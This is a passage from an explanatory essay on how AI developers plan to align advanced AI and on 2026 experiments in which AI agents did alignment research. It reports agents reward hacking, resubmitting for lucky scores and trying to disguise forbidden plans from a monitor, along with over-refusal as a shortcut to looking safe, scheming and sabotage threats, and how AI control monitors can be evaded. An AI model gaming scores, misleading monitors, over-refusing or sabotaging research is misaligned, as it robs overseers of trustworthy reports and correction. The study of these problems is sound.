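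Good judgments on the training examples don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues therefore propose searching for situations in which the model fails and adding them to its training.

They also plan for the possibility that all this fails and the model is misaligned. In this second line of defence, which researchers call AI control, the developer treats the model as a company would treat an employee it does not trust. It limits what the model can reach, keeps logs and confines the model's work to secure environments. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more. But a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide its bad behaviour, and an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and fail to report what it sees.

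The second line of defence makes Google DeepMind less dependent on a breakthrough than OpenAI was in 2023, because it could prevent harm even from a misaligned model. But it is another technical measure, and it becomes harder to maintain as the model becomes more capable than the people and systems guarding it.

Shah and colleagues differ less from OpenAI than it first appears in how they would use AI for safety research. They would begin with AI tools that assist their staff, then delegate increasingly complex tasks to AI. They believe AI will ultimately have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They expect elevated risk and little time for decisions during the transition, and say people will need efficient ways to check the results.

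Google DeepMind expects to need something like an automated alignment researcher, though it did not set out to build one. Little of OpenAI's 2023 plan would have worked without such a researcher, but Google DeepMind's oversight and security methods would still be useful if automation came late or worked poorly, at least while AI progress remained slow enough for people to keep up.

### Safe Superintelligence's single product

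Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. In its short founding statement, the company called its task "the most important technical problem of our time" and promised "one goal and one product". It planned to work on safety and capabilities together, "as technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety always stayed ahead.

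The founders did not mention governance, the public or what they would do if the breakthroughs failed to arrive. Their one institutional promise was that the company would be insulated from short-term commercial pressure, because it would have no product cycles and sell nothing before superintelligence. This directly addresses Leike's complaint a month earlier that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

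It is less clear what would hold the company to this promise. Fortune (2024) described Safe Superintelligence as a commercial enterprise, whereas a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. The founders wrote that their investors shared the company's aim, but described no legal safeguard in case the investors changed their minds. Such a safeguard might not have been enough either, since Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within days of the board firing him in 2023.

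By November 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, and when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how it would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research and the answer would "reveal itself". Patel doubted that $3 billion was enough, since by public estimates OpenAI was spending five or six billion dollars a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that other companies used much of their computing power to serve customers and divided the rest among many projects. He added that good ideas had often needed little computing power, citing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers developed on no more than 64 chips.

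In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in Safe Superintelligence and would supply enough of its newest systems to increase the company's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said the company now had research "worthy of scaling up". According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecast of the company's prospects, Safe Superintelligence has about 50 people and has raised roughly $8 billion so far, $5 billion of it from NVIDIA. Investors who put in that much may be patient, but they will eventually want a return.

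Safe Superintelligence has so far kept to its plan of releasing nothing early, and has published almost nothing about its work. FutureSearch found no model, product or paper in more than two years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a first product might be close, but none followed. Before investing, NVIDIA received what it called rare access to the company's closely guarded research, which it described only as a new direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned" AI.

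Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping its founding promise. They have no results to judge by, and the company has never publicly explained how it would measure whether safety is ahead of capabilities. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, published its poor result on ChatGPT's own training data, so other researchers could see where the method fell short. A company has some reason to keep capability advances from its competitors, but much less reason to withhold safety methods, which would do the most good if every developer used them.

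### Learning from release

Sutskever has become less certain of the plan to go straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether the company still intended to do so, he answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the market, where companies have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. But he thought progress might take longer than expected, and he saw value in releasing the most powerful AI so that people could see it. He thought essays about future AI persuade few people because even most researchers cannot imagine systems so different from the ones they use every day. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", which he said might affect the company's plans.

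He also said that any plan would involve gradual release, and the only question was what to release first. He could have meant that the company would release weaker models along the way, or that it would introduce a finished superintelligence slowly. In its announcement eight months later, NVIDIA still called Safe Superintelligence a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product, so the laboratory had not publicly dropped its original plan.

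Sutskever compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a system that already knows how to do every job. He expected a period of trial and error after release. Such a system would be harder to test in advance because it would keep changing after its developers had checked it. Keeping safety ahead of capabilities would then require continued checking in many workplaces at once, and a good result in the company's own laboratory would be far from enough.

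OpenAI had already made learning from released systems its main principle. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published by early 2025, explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. In that case, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history in this statement.

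Patel put a similar argument to Sutskever, using the examples of aircraft and Linux. Both became much more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he could not think of a technology that had become safe mostly through advance thought. The argument is good for harms that people can notice and survive. Shah and colleagues accept it for most risks but reject it for severe ones, where developers cannot wait for a failure. The argument also applies poorly to a model that behaves well in use because it detects that people are watching.

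OpenAI wrote that, in addition to releasing models, it tests them beforehand, tries to anticipate risks, and is cautious about assuming that present training methods will produce aligned systems by default. Like Google DeepMind, it wants several layers of safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. It thought there would probably be no single solution.

The company also sounded less confident than in 2023 about using AI to align superintelligence. It still believed this could work, but added that "it's not yet proven" and that later evidence might change its approach. The statement set no deadline for solving the problem and did not promise a share of computing power to the work.

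### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

OpenAI set new deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information described the idea as AI that can do research to improve itself.

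OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined the research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's use of AI agents had grown. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users, a tenth of the research staff, each used more than $7,000 worth. For every workday of human labour, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. As eWeek pointed out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and does not mean that agents could replace three researchers for each one employed.

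The agents still needed human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether they had succeeded, and found that success rates generally improved between January and July. Yet in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But the definition sets no required success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have, so it would be easy to declare the target met.

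OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. This is reasonable for measuring progress in programming, but it makes the results less informative about alignment, where researchers often disagree about whether a result is good.

The intern is mainly good at the ordinary engineering that Leike had expected the industry to automate anyway. According to OpenAI's figures, the largest use of agents in January 2026 was writing code for research and infrastructure. That use had grown since, as had technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

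OpenAI wants the 2028 system to advance both "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. It argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and that help with solving alignment is one reason to build it. This is plausible, but the emphasis has changed since 2023, when OpenAI announced a system meant specifically for alignment research.

The rest of the September post supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that much AI research aims to add an improvement in "model intelligence or performance" to one of its main models. It counted code, experiments and requests for technical help, but gave no measure of progress in alignment. It also did not say how much of the agents' work concerned alignment, or reserve any share for it. *Hello World*, a post introducing OpenAI's alignment blog, called alignment and safety research "the shared work of many teams" and said the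 company also has teams dedicated to it. This arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether alignment is getting its share of the new research capacity.

Developers would probably use either a general or a specialised automated researcher for capability research too, so a general one is not necessarily worse for safety. The effect on safety then depends heavily on how a company divides the system's time, and on whether alignment research is as easy to automate as capability research. OpenAI conceded that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research did not mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

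### Framing and the option not to build

Safe Superintelligence framed its work in the most technical terms of the three. Its founders defined both halves of their task as engineering and left no part of it to anyone else. But engineering cannot settle what goals a superintelligence should have, a question Sutskever later discussed. He suggested an AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel replied that AI systems would soon make up most sentient beings, so such an AI might not leave people in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. Selbst and colleagues thought that starting from technology might be a mistake in two situations, one of which is when the goal is contested, and the goal contested here would affect what happens to humanity.

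Google DeepMind chose a technical scope for its framing. Shah and colleagues leave society to set the threshold for severe harm, because they do not think the company should set it. OpenAI's framing was broader in 2025. OpenAI listed social disruption alongside misuse and misalignment as a way AI could fail, and wrote that societies would have to make some of the trade-offs democratically. A company can easily adopt a broad framing, though, and what each company would do if the technical work fell short matters more.

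Shah and colleagues explain when a model needs safeguards, and want its use to be guided by a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. They do not name a finding that should make Google DeepMind stop building. Their reason is competition rather than confidence in alignment, as they observe that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead. They leave that problem to wider discussion.

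OpenAI's position changed more between 2025 and 2026. In the earlier statement, it said that if a model's risks were unacceptable even given its benefits, it would work hard to reduce them "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". In the meantime, it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had made. All of these options apply only once the company has built the model. By September 2026, OpenAI was also promising to slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough, and it had briefly paused some training after a security incident that summer. It did not specify what level of risk would be unacceptable. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman went further in November and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human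 control, but they did not say where the first limit should be.

Sutskever told Patel that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, perhaps through an agreement, though he was not sure how to do it. His company has not publicly adopted such a cap. It has promised to keep safety ahead, which implies that it would slow down if safety fell behind, but it has not said how it would know or who would decide.

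The charge of solutionism fits Safe Superintelligence's founding plan better than any other plan discussed so far. The company expected breakthroughs to solve the alignment problem and planned to advance as fast as possible in the meantime. Commercial pressure explains this plan less well than it explains OpenAI's conduct, because Safe Superintelligence had chosen to have nothing to sell. However, the plan comes from a very short statement written partly to recruit engineers, and Sutskever has since shown more interest in public understanding and in limits than that statement suggests.

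## The 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do much of the work of aligning later systems, but they had little evidence that it could when they published their plans. In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers to work with Anthropic staff on safety projects, published three tests of the idea. They chose outcome-gradable research tasks, which a computer can score automatically. The AI agents did well on these, in some cases better than people. Another group, led from Princeton, gave agents two open-ended research questions with no score to aim at, and experts rejected the answers to both.

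### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

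The researchers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They could propose ideas, write code and train models, and they shared their findings on a forum. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the workspaces. To test an idea, a copy sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which compared them with the correct answers and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues had used the same measure, in which 1 means the whole gap has closed.

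Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent.

The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also worked much longer than the researchers, who would have put in 112 hours between them at eight hours a day for a week. The agents could also use the scoring server without limit, so they chose ideas partly by how well those ideas did on the same questions that produced the final score. Wen and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended testing such ideas on entirely new data. Still, a company can buy additional agent-hours, at $22 each, far more easily than it can hire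 experienced alignment researchers.

### What the agents discovered

One of the methods, Overlap Density, chooses which of the teacher's labels the student should learn from. It starts from the strong model's internal representation of each conversation, a list of numbers that places similar conversations close together. It then gives each example a higher score if

- a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the representation;
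- similar conversations have the same label;
- there are many similar conversations;
- the teacher is fairly sure of its label but not completely certain.

The method adds up these scores, keeps the best half of the examples and trains the student only on those. If the teacher prefers the first answer in nine out of ten similar conversations and the second answer in the tenth, the odd label is probably a mistake, and the method will tend to discard it. The method achieved a PGR of 0.75. It should work less well if the teacher is wrong about a whole group of similar conversations, because the wrong labels agree with one another. Burns and colleagues had found the same weakness in ordinary training, where students learned their teachers' systematic errors.

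In another, even simpler method, the student trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. The two researchers had tried training on the confident labels and on all the labels as separate methods, and neither scored above 0.23. Doing one after the other gave 0.68. Anyone in the field could have thought of this, but somebody had to try it, along with many other combinations that didn't work. The agents' main advantage may have been the number of things they could try.

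The agents made much better progress when each one started in a different direction. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still achieved almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In preliminary tests, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments instead of first testing an idea on a small scale.

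### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

Problems the agents had not seen are a better test of the discoveries. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

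The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and corrects the doubtful ones using the strong model's own preferences. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues thought they had elicited Sonnet's preferences poorly, since they had only asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the results had "vanished in production". That is fair for the one method the team tried, which was not the agents' best. The test doesn't show whether agents working directly on a large model would find methods that suit it.

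The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They exploited patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic said the team detected and disqualified the affected entries. That is some reassurance about the published figures, but the team was working on a small problem with known answers, where a suspicious result is relatively easy to investigate.

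Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research on outcome-gradable problems is "already practical", and that the main difficulty for alignment will be designing good tests. They also hoped that agents would find a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, which people could then use to train AI to judge less measurable work, such as research plans. The result on code suggests that no such method exists yet. Calculating a PGR also requires correct answers, so nobody could use one to check whether the method had worked for research planning. Anthropic called the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and said the success was certainly not a sign that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists.

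### From a repair tool to a research team

A month before the weak-to-strong study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had automated the more routine job of correcting a model's bad behaviour. Its agent starts with one example of the behaviour, guesses what kind of request causes it, and writes variations to test the guess. It also writes similar but harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. It then retrains the model repeatedly, adjusting the mixture of examples each time. People had already chosen the type of training, so A3 is closer to an automated repair tool than to a researcher.

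On a model with seven billion parameters, A3 reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark, with little change in the model's general abilities. The failure rate was only about 5% on the most unusual of the test questions that the agent had written itself. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to be careful when an agent both fixes a problem and writes the test. On another model, Llama 3.1, A3 reduced the failure rate by only a little over two percentage points, and it had to use 85% of the training data to keep the model from losing its other abilities.

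In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a similar job with far more freedom (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten common alignment failures and assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. Other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each group of five then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and a separate AI monitor checked the code. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or having the small model copy a more capable one.

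The agents tried to improve several benchmarks for the same failure at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, it has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these figures, so with three benchmarks it is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the three gaps. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0 because the score on one benchmark did not improve. A method that closes 0.6 of every gap gets 0.6 on both measures. The geometric mean therefore rewards methods that reduce the failure in general over methods that do very well on particular tests.

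The precaution was necessary. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 71% of that gap on this benchmark, but on two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

In the main experiment, the agents made progress on all ten failures:

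| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
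| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | none submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions for needless advantage | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | none submitted |
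| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The 30 human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours on each idea. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. An idea counted as zero if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities or left at least one benchmark no better than before.

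The human researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a result, so they could not improve it. This is a severe handicap under a geometric mean, because one benchmark can reduce a good idea's score to zero, and its author never finds out which. The agents saw their scores after every attempt. On average, a team of five took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, so in most cases their early attempts were no better than what people had proposed without feedback. The agents' advantage seems to have come largely from being able to try again after seeing their scores.

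The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and some of those will have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest would probably look about five points better than it really was. That exaggerates the differences in the table but is too little to explain most of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also thought that researchers at the leading companies might have done better, with more time and stronger incentives.

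Anthropic repeated the warning about feedback when it announced the study, but it was less careful with its most prominent figures. It reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and that human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. One of those ideas closed 68%, although it failed the check on general abilities.

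For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were much alike. The small model gives the right answer to a plain question but often abandons it under pressure, so both methods train it to give the same answer in both cases. This training could teach the model to contradict whatever a user adds. To avoid this, the agents' method uses pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, and the model must accept the first and correct the second. This is a clever refinement of a published approach. Most of the agents' work also refined published approaches, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same known technique.

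Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting directions helped a great deal. The findings may differ because the August agents all began with a survey of well-studied problems and could find good starting points there. If so, human direction will matter most where the literature offers little help.

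### How far the gains extend

The agents' methods also worked on tests they had not optimised for. Models trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for each of the ten failures. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, though none had more than about 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to another and tries to make it misbehave, while an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

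The improvement was much smaller for deception than for prompt injection, however. For prompt injection, the rating in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest rating and close to the 79% of the gap closed on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though the method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in conversation as the winner. By the end, the agents may have been improving the benchmark score without making the model more honest.

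The models also became worse at following instructions, which the headline results do not show. Their scores on this fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they used so few test questions that they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They write that this check "rules out a collapse" but does not establish that the model is as capable as before.

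In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored about 22 out of 100. Another method scored 48, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to make a model look safe. The agents would probably have settled on that approach if nobody had anticipated the problem, so people still had to decide what counted as a good result.

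The experiment closest to the companies' plans used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours the agent found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data. But the early version had already had some safety training, and the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that was used for the final score. The two models are also nearly equal in ability, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a system far more capable than its supervisor. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which is how developers usually make a model more capable.

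They also searched the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warned that a more determined agent might not reveal them. Eight attempts to mislead a reviewer is a small number, but it is a bad sign in a system meant to help people find deception in other models.

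Another version of the study has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The restriction to "well-characterized" failures is important because a failure that is new, very rare or visible only after days of independent work may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise against. Chen and colleagues expected alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities because capability researchers can get feedback more easily.

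### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without a benchmark. Their group included Seth Lazar, who had earlier called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. They classed the April study as a task that a computer can verify, and pointed out that much research can't be verified this way. Someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach has failed.

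They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to chips for experiments. It could not look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work.

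The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. The agents had also begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors. But they abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

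The agents also made poor use of their resources. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the objections that the experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. It isn't clear that the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

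Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. They plan further tests with newer models, which may well do better. They also looked for reward hacking and found no significant cases, so the agents don't seem to have cheated.

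Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents in the August study, so lack of general ability cannot be the whole explanation. One difference is that those agents could submit about 150 methods for each failure and needed only one to succeed. A reliable score also makes up for poor judgment. Dropping an idea after a 30-minute trial is sensible if the trial measures what matters, but in open-ended research a quick negative result may only mean that the experiment was too small. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents were bad at telling whether the idea or the size of the experiment was at fault.

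The three Anthropic studies make a good case that agents can already do useful alignment research cheaply on tasks whose outcomes can be graded, provided that people choose several good tests and check the winning methods on new ones. The case is weaker for large models, where one method failed to transfer and the most promising result covers only ten kinds of failure. Replication outside Anthropic would also strengthen the case, and it is possible because all three teams released their code.

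None of this shows that agents can do the work that OpenAI built the Superalignment team to automate, such as deciding which alignment experiments are worth doing. In the Anthropic studies, people did much of that work before the agents started, by choosing the problem and defining success. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could tell that the answers were bad, but some tasks are harder to supervise because success depends on human judgment that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks partly for safety, citing the argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that people may not notice an agent's mistakes on them.

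## Whether alignment research can be delegated to AI

In the 2026 experiments, AI agents did well on alignment problems that a computer could score and badly on two open-ended questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect AI to eventually do both kinds of work. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have each argued that this could work, though neither thinks it is certain to.

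### The case for delegation

Leike starts from the claim that research is easier to check than to produce. He told Filan in 2023 that reading a paper and recognising a good idea is much easier than writing such a paper. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic research in general. Checking is not easier for every task. In an example from the talk, scribbling a signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine.

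In an online discussion, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, readers of Leike's 2022 proposal argued about how much easier alignment research is to check than to produce. One placed it somewhere between mathematics, where a proof is much easier to check than to find, and fields that rest on complicated judgments, where checking is hardly easier. Leike, who took part in the discussion, thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, but was generally optimistic about people with AI assistance. He also pointed out that if reviewers reject a good proposal, the system can use some more computing power to generate others, whereas a bad proposal that they accept may end up in a real system.

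Delegation also gives people an easier target. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that people don't have to align superintelligence directly. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Carlsmith argues for this route in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If people could work out unaided how to align a superintelligence, they could also build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, which should be no harder, and have its help with the rest. In principle, then, delegation works wherever human research alone would, and perhaps in other cases too, since people might manage to build the researcher even if they couldn't align a superintelligence themselves. In practice, a company could still fail by trusting bad AI research that human researchers would not have produced.

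The most urgent reason to delegate is lack of time. If AI does the work of making AI more capable while safety research depends on a small number of people, Carlsmith expects those people to run out of time. AI labour is also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. Delegation might be avoidable if the problem turns out to be easy, progress is slow, the world agrees on a long pause, or AI helps scientists copy human brains into software, which would provide much faster human researchers. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on any of these. Time pressure is the main reason delegation looks necessary, but that pressure depends heavily on the companies' own choices, since they partly control how fast AI improves.

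### Trusting the first researcher

An automated researcher is useful only if its developers can trust it, and establishing that trust is itself an alignment problem. Filan asked Leike what would be left for such a system to solve. Leike replied that a superintelligence would be much harder to align than a system built only for alignment research, because it could do many more things and people would want much greater confidence in the result. Carlsmith also doesn't think the plan is circular. He argues that people may not need deep new theories of alignment to build an AI that can develop them, just as they don't need to do a great deal of physics to build an AI that can do physics.

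These replies fail if any system able to do good alignment research is already dangerous. A participant in the 2022 discussion attributed roughly this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but did not find it compelling. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously. He worries about scheming, in which an AI system works against its developers to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. In 2025 Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first good automated researchers might resemble them if they arrived soon. Such systems might also do useful work on limited tasks without long-term goals. If they did scheme, developers would have to detect and prevent it, or extract research from a system working against them. He calls the second option scary and would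 first look for a different plan, such as slowing down.

How thoroughly reviewers need to check research also depends on how much they trust whoever produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented a story so detailed and consistent. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of human research usually assume that a colleague is trying to get things right, so they look for honest mistakes. If they can't assume this of an AI system, they have to check its work more thoroughly or find other evidence of whether it can be trusted, for example from its behaviour on tasks they can judge.

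A participant in the 2022 discussion illustrated the difficulty with invented numbers. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ short texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Another participant objected that the same counting applies to proposals written by people, and thought it only partly true that almost all of those are persuasive but bad. The reply was that people don't pick proposals at random and usually aren't trying to fool the reviewer. The exchange shows that reviewers rely on how a proposal was produced as well as on how it looks.

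Leike thought the evidence for trusting AI had improved during 2025. Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November, as measured by automated audits like Petri's, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. He called the measure very imperfect, and said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what the models produced. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models are better aligned, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Both posts came before the security incident that led OpenAI to pause some training in the summer of 2026.

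Even if the first system is trustworthy, later ones may not be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of agents helps show that the next is safe. If each of ten such assessments had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). However, people can stay involved in the chain. Carlsmith distinguishes building an automated researcher from handing everything over to it, and thinks human review could in principle still add safety once the system is better at research than people.

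### Errors that reviewers miss

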